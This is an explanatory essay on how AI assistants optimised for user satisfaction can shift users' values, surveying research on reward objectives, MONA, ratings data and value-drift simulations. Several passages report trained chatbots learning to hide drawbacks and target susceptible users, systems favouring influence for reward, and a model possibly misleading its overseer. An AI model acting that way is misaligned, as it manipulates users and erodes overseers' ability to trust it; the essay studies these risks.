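Disapproval can be more informative than approval. If a nudge has changed someone's tastes and they still dislike the result, the nudge has probably failed. But regret isn't conclusive. Cheragh, for example, would regret writing her novel only because writing it had raised her standards.

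Later approval is the weakest evidence that help succeeded when the person would have been just as glad of the opposite, as Mary would have been with her insurance, or when the helper created the values behind the approval and removed the alternatives, as the clown's father did. Approval is also weak evidence about the original choice when it comes from love for someone who is in the person's life only because of that choice.

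When we don't know whether any of this applies, Harman treats later gladness as good evidence unless there is a reason to doubt it, while Howard distrusts it until something else supports it. Harman's approach seems reasonable for someone deciding how to spend an evening. Howard's seems better for anyone with the power to change another person's values, especially if they also gain from that person's approval, as a company does when it trains an AI assistant on its users' ratings.

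## What does an AI assistant do when it is set to satisfy a changing person?

Developers often train an AI assistant to maximise a score. If the score is meant to measure a user's satisfaction and the user's values can change, the developers have to choose, perhaps without noticing, which self's values to base it on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, much as Leila asked Joe.

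Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy eating, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. Unlike Joe, who had nothing to gain by talking Leila out of her worries, the assistant gets a better score for talking Alice out of hers.

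### A model of a person who can change

Computer scientists often use a Markov decision process to model a system that makes a series of choices. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function gives the step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

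The standard model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in, and let the system's actions affect which one the person has next. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Two of the person's reward functions may score the same action differently, so we can't say which policy has the highest total score until we decide which scores to add up.

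In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he has his original views at the next step.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob initially wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he does become one, he wants the system always to show them, even if he later stops being one. The case is "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function he could come to have.

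Whether the system influenced Bob depends on how he would have developed without it. The model uses an inaction baseline, which is how a person's reward function would have developed if the system had always done nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes any course of development more or less likely than it would be under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it influences the person. This influence can be a side effect, so the system doesn't have to aim at changing Bob.

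### Satisfying each self at the time

A natural objective is to add up how satisfied the person is at each step, using the reward function they have at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Suppose Bob starts with his original views and the horizon is *h* steps. If the system shows him conspiracy theories throughout, the first step costs 100 and each later step gains 100:

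doing nothing = 10*h*

influencing Bob = −100 + 100(*h* − 1) = 100*h* − 200

Over two steps, influencing Bob scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

A stronger objection from Bob would only delay this. If he scored the first step at −1,000,000, influencing him would still yield a higher total score after a little over 11,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two reward functions, predictable effects and no way to reverse the change. If the system can get a higher average score per step after influencing the person than it ever could without doing so, influence is the best policy over a long enough horizon, because the initial loss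 happens only once and the gain keeps growing.

If Bob objected more strongly when the horizon was longer, Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and there is no obvious point at which the two should stop.

Influence can score higher on the objective even when every self opposes it. In another example, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the system changes them, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 afterwards. Over ten steps, inaction totals 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. This resembles Bykvist's Case 4, the choice between the village and the city.

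On the diagonal view, the influenced person is better off, and that may be right. Carroll and colleagues think an assistant should still respect the wishes of someone whose selves all agree. Both can be true, because what would be good for a person doesn't determine what a helper may do to them.

### Satisfying the self who gave the instructions

Developers could instead score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. Later preferences then wouldn't affect the score, which might remove the system's reason to change the person. If Bob starts with his original views, the best policy is to leave him alone.

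But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences. The best policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he returned to his original views, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob about his preferences again from time to time might not help, because he would repeat the ones that the system had preserved.

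Lock-in can also mean keeping people away from new experiences. The paper describes a cooking game in which a player at first likes only delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy any task more by doing it. A robot partner that optimises for the player's initial preferences has an incentive to stop them from putting an onion in a pot, because they might start to like doing it.

An assistant that scores by a person's initial preferences can also drive the person away from those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and score each step at −10. To complete the example, suppose that the ambitious Derek scores each step spent on poetry at 10 and any other step at 0.

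Over ten steps, encouraging him scores 100 by his initial preferences and leaving him alone scores 0, so the assistant makes him a poet and keeps him one. If we instead score each step by the preferences he has at the time, he gets 10 for the first step and a combined −90 for the other nine, a total of −80, because the assistant has done what he originally wanted and made him miserable. The best policy would be the same even if he hated poetry a hundred times as much, because the assistant counts only his initial preferences.

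The assistant could consult Derek at every step and plan according to his preferences at the time. It would let him stop writing once he hated it. But in this model his ambition returns when he stops, so the assistant would encourage him to write again. He would keep starting and stopping, like someone in Bykvist's marriage case who keeps marrying and divorcing.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R(θ, *t*) is the score that the reward function θ gives step *t*. The person's reward function is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θₕ at the end. All the sums are expected values.

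| Objective | What the system maximises | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R(θₜ, *t*) | The self who lives through a moment should judge it | It can pay to create selves who are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Sum of R(θₕ, *t*) | People judge better in retrospect | Earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | Sum of R(θ₀, *t*) | The system seems to gain nothing by changing the person | Lock-in, and possibly misery for later selves |
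| Natural shifts reward | Sum of R(θ, *t*), weighted by the probability of θ at step *t* under inaction | People would change anyway, and this avoids lock-in | It can't help people improve on how they would have developed, and can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Sum of R(θₜ, *t*), using only policies that leave the person's development as it would be under inaction | It satisfies people without influencing them | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
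| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, *t*), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Some influence pays at once, and the system can do less |
| Privileged reward | Sum of R(θ*, *t*) for one chosen θ* | Some states of mind are better judges | Someone has to choose θ*, and satisfying it can still change the person for the worse |
| Unanimity ("ParetoUD") | No total: every θ must score the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and worse for none | No self loses by its own standards | Often only inaction passes |

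Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people. The system gains by influencing Bob even over a single step, because he ends that step as a conspiracy theorist and scores it at 100, whereas he would have scored inaction at 10. With Derek, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, so that his ambition returns and he approves of his miserable career.

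The natural shifts objective protects Bob, who would have kept his original views if the system had done nothing. But it also makes Derek a poet, because he too would have kept his ambition.

### Which self does each objective serve?

Most of these objectives resemble a standard philosophers have proposed for people. The table assumes that Bob starts with his original views and that the horizon is longer than two steps.

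| Objective | Influences Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? | Closest philosophical standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Yes | No | The concurrent self |
| Final reward | Yes | Yes, until the last step | The later, approving self |
| Initial reward | No | Yes | The earlier self |
| Natural shifts reward | No | Yes | None |
| Constrained real-time reward | No | No | The concurrent self, with a ban on influence |
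| Myopic reward | No | Yes | The present self, but without its concern for the future |
| Privileged reward | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | The idealised self |
| Unanimity | No | No | Approval by every self |

Real-time reward is the closest match to the concurrence requirement, since both count what people want at the time they get it. But the requirement is a claim about welfare, and someone who accepts it needn't think a helper may create new wants in order to satisfy them. Bykvist also sets aside irrational attitudes before comparing lives, whereas a reward function learned from someone's clicks includes them.

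Final reward resembles Thaler and Sunstein's standard that people should be better off "as judged by themselves", but only loosely. On Pettigrew's reading, the judgement must be well informed, whereas under final reward a person's approval counts even if the system has just deceived them.

An assistant that optimizes initial reward treats a person's first instructions like an advance directive, except that nobody can revoke θ₀ the way a competent person can revoke a directive. Carroll and colleagues compare initial reward to the view, discussed by Parfit, that rational people act on their present aims. The comparison fits better if the assistant consults the person again at each step, since θ₀ stays fixed when the person's present aims change.

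Privileged reward could represent idealised preferences. The paper's examples are attempts to correct for cognitive biases and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But the formula works with any θ*, so deciding which one is ideal takes a separate judgement. The ideal state of mind may also be unreachable, and a fully informed Derek might still want to be a poet.

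Pettigrew's weighted average of the selves who exist in an outcome is not one of the eight, but we can apply it to Bob. If his original self has weight *w*, a life of conspiracy theories scores −100*h* × *w* + 100*h* × (1 − *w*), and being left alone scores 10*h*. The system should then leave him alone only if *w* is at least 0.45, and it can't work out from the scores how much weight his original self should have.

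### Why unanimity often permits only inaction

The unanimity objective is meant to avoid choosing between selves. Its first condition is that a policy must score at least as high as inaction under every reward function, however unlikely, that the person could come to have under some policy. Inaction always meets this condition. In Bob's case, showing him any conspiracy theories scores lower than inaction under his original reward function, so the system can only do nothing.

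This also means that a more capable assistant may be allowed to do less, because if it could turn people into more kinds of person, more possible selves would have a veto. It is hard to see why a self who would exist only if the assistant behaved badly should have a veto. Bricker made a similar objection to pooling the attitudes of all a person's possible selves.

Sometimes the selves do agree. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade them to become either. The cook and the teacher would each be glad of their own career, but all of Taylor's selves think staying stuck is worst. The unanimity objective therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career.

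But agreement between selves doesn't guarantee that influence is good for the person. In another example from the paper, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, and he scores his life at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims to. An assistant could make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. All his possible selves prefer that he drink two units rather than one, so the unanimity objective favours frightening him. Yet he would then score his life at −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

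Carroll and colleagues describe the unanimity condition as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test for nudges, though they note that his test uses people's aggregate utilities. Because of this difference, the two tests give opposite results in both of Pettigrew's adoption cases. In Happy Parent, the person's present self vetoes a nudge that passes Pettigrew's test. In Unhappy Parent, the person's present and future selves both prefer parenthood, so the nudge meets the unanimity condition, even though he would value his life far less afterwards.

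Charlie's case and Unhappy Parent both go wrong because each self compares what happens with what would have happened under inaction, but no self judges whether it would be better to be a different self. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another. That would bring in second-order preferences, which can also change.

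### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

In Bob's case, influence brings a net gain only over three or more steps, so one possible remedy is to make systems plan less far ahead. This prevents some influence, because a system that plans one step at a time can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps to work, and it may not have time to make up for any initial loss from influencing someone.

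But some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now, although readers who feel cheated may trust the site less later. A system with a longer horizon can account for this loss and choose real news, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Yet the same change could let a system learn that addicting users increases its reward, so removing one incentive to influence users may create another.

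It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video site recommends whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses only one video at a time, but the prediction depends on everything the user watches afterwards. If the site repeatedly retrains the system on the results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up recommending the same videos as one that plans over the whole session.

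*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a more careful way of shortening the horizon. The method trains a system on one step at a time, but an overseer adds a reward for actions that seem likely to be useful later. In experiments on tasks such as writing code and assessing loan applications, the method prevented undesirable strategies that needed several steps. It failed when the overseer's reward depended on how the actions had turned out, much as the video site's predictions do.

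The experiments didn't involve people whose preferences changed, so they are only indirect evidence about influence on users. Farquhar and colleagues also say that the method can't stop bad behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The system could also gain by misleading the overseer who has to approve each step.

### The same numbers with a different story

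Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired.

These scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though some would find that paternalistic, and hardly anyone would want the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But any objective that depends only on the scores and on how actions change them must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right answer in each case, no general formula of this kind can reliably find it.

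This is the paper's most important result. It doesn't depend on the weaknesses of any particular objective, so a ninth or tenth formula would have the same problem. To tell Bob from Diana, an assistant would need information that the model leaves out, such as whether the new attitude rests on false beliefs or whether the person can direct and stop the change. A good enough description of what each person values might in principle include this information and so give Bob and Diana different numbers, but developers would have to get all of it from people's ratings and behaviour.

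### What the model assumes

The model makes the designer's task easier than it is. It assumes full knowledge of the reward functions a person could have and of how the system's actions would change them. In practice, developers would have to learn these from data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still lack realistic tests of how well systems follow a user's preferences over long periods. The model also assumes that the designers care only about the user's welfare, but companies want to make money too. Carroll and colleagues reasonably argue that these simplifications strengthen their conclusion, since the problem remains even with full knowledge and good intentions.

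A less harmless assumption in the model is that some action counts as doing nothing. It is unclear what this would be for a social media feed. Researchers have compared feeds to chronological posts, to random posts and to having no platform at all, and the same feed could count as influencing people on one comparison but not on another.

The reward functions also mix values with moods and beliefs, so learning a new fact could count as a change in the person's reward function. Several objectives need a common scale because they compare totals scored by different selves. One advantage of the unanimity objective is that it doesn't need one. The examples are small cases with invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

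### Training methods and later work

Carroll and colleagues also matched their objectives to the training methods of 2024. Recommender systems that planned ahead to maximise clicks came closest to the real-time reward objective, because users clicked on what they wanted at the time. Training a model on one user's stated preferences and then optimising it over long simulated conversations would come closest to the initial reward objective.

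The standard method for chatbots was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. This resembles final reward if we treat each word as a step, because people judge an answer after reading all of it, and myopic reward if we treat each reply as a step. Paid raters gave much of this feedback, and in those cases the system gained by influencing the raters, not necessarily the users.

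Later the same year, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. Those who did it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. A system that maximizes real-time reward over two steps would be expected to do the same, though the researchers admit that the setting was unrealistic.

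In another setting, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it, even when those users made up just 2 per cent of the total. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. A language model played the users, so the experiments are good evidence that training can produce such strategies, but not that real users' values would change.

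Asking for feedback later can help if the problem is users' false beliefs. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. They then tested both on 200 people with requirements such as a television with a certain resolution.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
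|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is a large improvement, but the shoppers' requirements stayed the same. Their later ratings were better because they had learned whether the product met those requirements. If an assistant had persuaded them that resolution doesn't matter, they might have been just as satisfied with the wrong television.

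Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that the model should include a system's effect on preferences, but object that the unanimity objective would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They argue that influence is unavoidable and often good, so developers should set limits on it. In their proposal, a system tries to improve the person's wellbeing, but may shift their preferences only so far and may not create too much conflict between their immediate wants and their deeper values. The person should also endorse the result according to the preferences they end up with.

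Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch and haven't tested it. Endorsement at the end has the same weakness as final reward, because the system may have produced the endorsement. The proposal therefore depends heavily on its other limits. Someone has to decide how large a change is too large, and a strict limit could rule out learning to love music as well as joining a cult. A limit on size alone would also treat Bob and Diana alike, because their preferences change by the same amount.

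## Do AI assistants change what users value, and how should their help be judged?

Bob and Diana are invented, and a language model played the users in the experiments on manipulative chatbots. By 2026 there was also evidence from real people. Records of ordinary conversations show how often users let an assistant make judgements for them, and experiments show whether talking to an assistant changes what people say they value.

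### Value judgements in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into thinking that jobs matter more than wildlife, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their view.

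A transcript rarely shows what a person's authentic values are, so the researchers couldn't check directly whether a new value was a distortion or a genuine development. They measured the potential for distortion instead, by asking how far the user left value judgements to the assistant. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model graded the rest. These examples come from its instructions:

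| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| None | A user wonders whether to leave a partner who doesn't share their hobby, and the assistant asks what matters to them in the relationship |
| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the assistant says it was |
| Moderate | A user wants to study art but their parents want engineering, and the assistant says firmly that the parents are right |
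| Severe | Over 50 messages, a user asks for a verdict at every turn on whether to leave a partner who lied |

Under the instructions, only some influence on values counts as distortion. An assistant may ask questions that help users clarify their values, offer several perspectives, teach, or help with a goal the user has already chosen. Repeated pushback from the user counts as a sign that they are working out their own view.

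This test, like Ammann's, is based on who directs the process, so the researchers didn't have to decide whether art is better than engineering. But under this test, an assistant that only agrees with the user's own value judgements counts as harmless. Someone who complained about their marriage every night, and was always told that their feelings were valid, might gradually stop caring about the marriage even if every conversation scored "none". The researchers couldn't have detected this because they graded each conversation separately.

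Severe cases were rare. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, there would be at least 10,000 severe cases of each kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. These estimates are rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

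The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages drafted by the assistant and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements, but they could only have found them if users had recognised the harm in the same conversation, and someone whose values an assistant had changed might not regret the change.

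### How users rated these conversations

To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average, whether the risk was to their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs that their value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret.

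This is good evidence that a user's approval doesn't show that an assistant has left their judgement intact. It is weaker evidence that users like being steered, because few people rate conversations and we don't know how these users would have rated a different answer. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users or in which conversations users rated.

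If developers train on such ratings, they may reward the behaviour. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, a system that scores answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not make such behaviour much more or less common. The model had also been trained for honesty and harmlessness, so it seems to have avoided the bias in the raw ratings without correcting the problem.

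### A shift that faded by the next task

An assistant may influence people's values even when it leaves the judgement to them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they answered a questionnaire about their own values.

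For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to act as thinking partners and not to recommend an action or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The researchers measured the balance between personal focus (values such as independence, achievement and power) and social focus (values such as tradition, security and concern for others). Compared with the people who only read the summary, those who talked to a model moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These shifts, on a six-point scale, are between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from people giving more importance to achievement and power, while their concern for others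 hardly fell.

By the third dilemma, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The effect seems to have lasted for one task, though a sample of this size could have missed a small lasting change. Rahman and colleagues think the effect changed which values were active during a judgement and left people's broader priorities the same. That is closer to a change of mood than to Aneri's change after years in the police. But a short-lived shift can have lasting effects if the person accepts the job during the conversation.

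Participants rated the models on qualities such as trustworthiness, intelligence and answer quality, but none of these ratings reliably predicted how far a participant's values had shifted. All seven measures together explained only 7.5 per cent of the variation, which was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought their values had changed, so some may have noticed.

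The experiment doesn't show exactly what caused the shift. Talking to a model took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time for thought may have contributed. The dilemmas were also other people's, and people might react differently to their own.

Chatbots can have longer-lasting effects when their designers intend them to. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports persistent changes in the direction the researchers chose. According to Rahman and colleagues, five-minute chats of this kind changed people's moral judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Participants found both kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. These were specific moral judgements, so the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing. Neither tested what happens when someone discusses one decision with an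 assistant for months.

### Approval on reflection and long-term wellbeing

If neither ratings nor later regret reliably shows whether an assistant has helped, developers need another standard. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who wants a working program may be happy not to learn how to write one.

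This standard gives more weight to what users endorse on reflection than to their immediate ratings. It can also count a change of values as good, since people often endorse such changes after careful thought. But someone whose values are changing might endorse different things depending on when they reflect. A designer could ask users about their lives months later, but their approval would be weak evidence if the assistant had helped form the values behind it.

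A person's long-term wellbeing can also conflict with what they approve of on reflection. They might endorse a demanding vocation while knowing it will make them less happy. A designer who measured only happiness would then count good help in pursuing it as a failure.

### Support for the user's agency

Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, even if the aim is to help them. On this view, the assistant should help users understand their situation, form their own plans and carry them out. Users decide by their present values but may change their minds later. This suits people whose values are changing for good reasons, because the assistant needn't judge whether the new values are better than the old ones.

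Designers can measure part of this by checking transcripts for who makes the value judgements and whether the assistant offers more than one perspective. But participants in the thinking-partner experiment made the final decisions themselves, and their priorities still shifted. Even an assistant that never gives a verdict chooses which considerations to mention and how long to discuss them.

Agency doesn't require people to do everything themselves. Sharma and colleagues don't consider people with GPS disempowered if they lose the skill of navigating by the stars. They also accept that people sometimes defer to others for good reasons, as patients do to doctors. They say an assistant should put immediate safety before empowerment when a user is in acute crisis.

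### Norms for the assistant's role

We could also judge an assistant by the duties of its role, as we judge a doctor or a teacher. Doctors have great influence over patients, so they are trained and held to principles such as respect for autonomy. Kanwal and Tran describe a related proposal, "full-stack alignment", which would represent norms, roles and obligations explicitly instead of reducing them to preferences.

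Such norms needn't favour any one of the user's selves. A good careers adviser has much the same duties to a client who wants to become a priest as to one who wants to leave the priesthood. Designers could check whether an assistant gives accurate information, discloses conflicts of interest and refers people elsewhere when it should, which is easier than auditing the user's future values.

The difficulty is that a general-purpose assistant may act as a secretary, tutor and confidant in the same evening. If you ask for a letter, a secretary should write it, but a confidant might ask whether you really want to send it. Someone also has to write the norms for these roles, and a company that profits from long conversations has a reason to favour itself.

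### Limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on an assistant's influence and suggest several ways to measure most of them. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.

| Limit | Requirement | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little lasting conflict between the person's wants, goals, identity and values | How much the choices that each would favour differ |
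| Reflective endorsement | Little dissatisfaction by the preferences the person ends up with | Whether they would prefer that things had gone differently |
| Bounded influence | Preferences change only so far and so fast compared with a baseline | Distance between their expected preferences with the assistant and under the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't grow | Accuracy of the person's beliefs or forecasts |
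| Empowerment | The less sure the assistant is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | How strongly their actions affect what happens next |

The proposal gives weight to more than one self, because the final self judges the result while the limit on influence partly protects the values the person would otherwise have had. The epistemic limit also helps distinguish cases that a limit on size couldn't. It would stop the system from showing Bob conspiracy theories, because they are false, but would let the trainer encourage Diana to exercise.

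People whose values change for good reasons may still exceed the limit on speed. For example, someone who learns that a trusted leader has lied to them may reasonably change a great deal in a week. The baseline needn't be inaction, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational assistant might be compared with a human tutor. They accept that a baseline without intervention works badly when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination.

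Comparing expected preferences can also miss large changes. Suppose we rate someone's religious commitment from 0 to 10, and it would stay at 5 without the assistant. With the assistant, it is equally likely to end at 1 or 9. The expected rating is 5 with or without the assistant, so by this measure the assistant has no influence, even though it is certain to change the person's commitment by 4 points.

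The inner conflict that the proposal is meant to limit can also be part of a good change. A person who is beginning to doubt their faith may want to pray even though they think prayer is pointless. An assistant could reduce this conflict by talking them out of either attitude, but they might be better off living with the conflict for a while.

### Keeping the assistant's picture of the user up to date

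*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) advises designers to store users' goals and values in an assistant's memory, but also cites evidence that people's stated preferences drift. An assistant that remembers an old preference may keep acting on it after the user has changed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use a simulation to study this risk in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*.

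The simulation has 1,000 users, each with an assistant that keeps a model of the user's values. In the simplest version, two forces act on the user's values *V*. The assistant pulls them towards its model *M*, and experience pulls them towards *E*, the values that best suit current social conditions. The assistant meanwhile updates *M* towards *V*:

change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

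change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's influence, *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its model. If social conditions drift at a steady speed *s*, the user's values eventually trail behind them by a fixed distance:

lag = (*s* ÷ *w*) × (1 + *α* ÷ *λ*)

With the paper's default values for *s* and *w*, 0.002 and 0.05, a user without an assistant lags by 0.04. An assistant with *α* and *λ* both at 0.1 doubles the lag to 0.08, because it keeps pulling the user back towards an outdated picture. If the assistant updates five times as fast, with *λ* at 0.5, the lag falls to 0.048. In the full simulation, which also includes random changes and influence from other people, users recovered much more slowly after a sudden change in social conditions when their assistants had strong influence and updated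 slowly.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". In the simulation, people use an assistant more when its model matches their values. If the user and the assistant are both out of date in the same way, the user sees no reason to stop relying on it. Flattery makes this worse by hiding any mismatch.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The assistant can pull users only towards their past values, so we should expect more influence to leave them further behind. Real assistants may pull people towards new values, as the thinking partners did. The model also counts users as better off when their values fit social conditions. By that measure, Pettigrew's person who learns to like living under oppression has adapted well. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim here and accept that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

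Fast updating favours the present self, and it lets an assistant keep up with a user who has good reasons to change. But it doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones, or a lasting change from a passing mood. Tomašev and colleagues warn that fast updating could make the system oscillate. An assistant that updated its model of the user straight after a conversation might also treat a shift that the conversation had caused as what the user wanted. Designers can measure how well the model matches what users say about themselves, but a close match doesn't show that the assistant is helping. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that most measures used for language models don't allow for changing preferences.

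### A user who may leave her religious community

Suppose Naomi, who is 24, belongs to a close religious community. In January, she tells an assistant with a long memory that she has doubts, and asks it to help her keep the community's rules. By April, she has read about the community's history, talked to a former member and concluded that some of its central claims are false, though she still loves the people and the singing. In June, she decides to leave and asks the assistant to write to her parents for her. If she leaves, she will come to value her independence and be glad she left, but if she stays, she will be glad she kept faith with her family.

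| Standard | April: should it still urge her to keep the rules? | June: should it write the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection and wellbeing | Only if she would still want this after careful thought | Yes, but it should ask whether she will have support and somewhere to live |
| Agency | It should ask what she wants now | It should help her put the letter in her own words |
| Role norms | A tutor or secretary has no duty to urge her | A secretary would write it, and a counsellor would first talk it over |
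| Limits on preference change | Not by hiding facts or playing on her fears | Yes, if its own influence has stayed within the limits |
| Fast updating | No, once its model records her change of mind | Yes, if its latest model says she wants to leave |

In April, Naomi, like Leila at breakfast, has considered her earlier request and changed her mind, so it no longer binds the assistant. None of the standards requires the assistant to hold her to it, though a slow update or a tight limit on change could have that effect in practice. Her reading and her talk with the former member are also good signs that she is directing the change herself.

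It is harder to say whether leaving would be good for her. She may be lonely for a year and then build a life she loves. A designer who measured her wellbeing after six months might conclude that the assistant should have encouraged her to stay, but might conclude the opposite after five years. Her approval won't settle the question either, since she would approve of whichever choice she made.

The agency standard gives the assistant the clearest guidance, because the assistant can follow it and help Naomi without ranking the two lives. It can help her check historical claims, find out what leaving would involve and talk to people who stayed as well as people who left. Her own part in the work also matters. If the assistant writes every word of the letter to her parents, she may later feel, like some users in the Claude study, that it wasn't really her speaking. A draft that starts from what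 she wants to tell them carries less of that risk.

But the assistant may sway her choice. In the thinking-partner experiment, people gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones, and Naomi is weighing her independence against tradition and family. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would have a lasting effect on her, but even a brief effect could matter if she sent the letter that night. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before a conversation or after a delay. Naomi could do something similar by writing down what matters to her before she opens the assistant, and rereading the letter after a few days away from the assistant.

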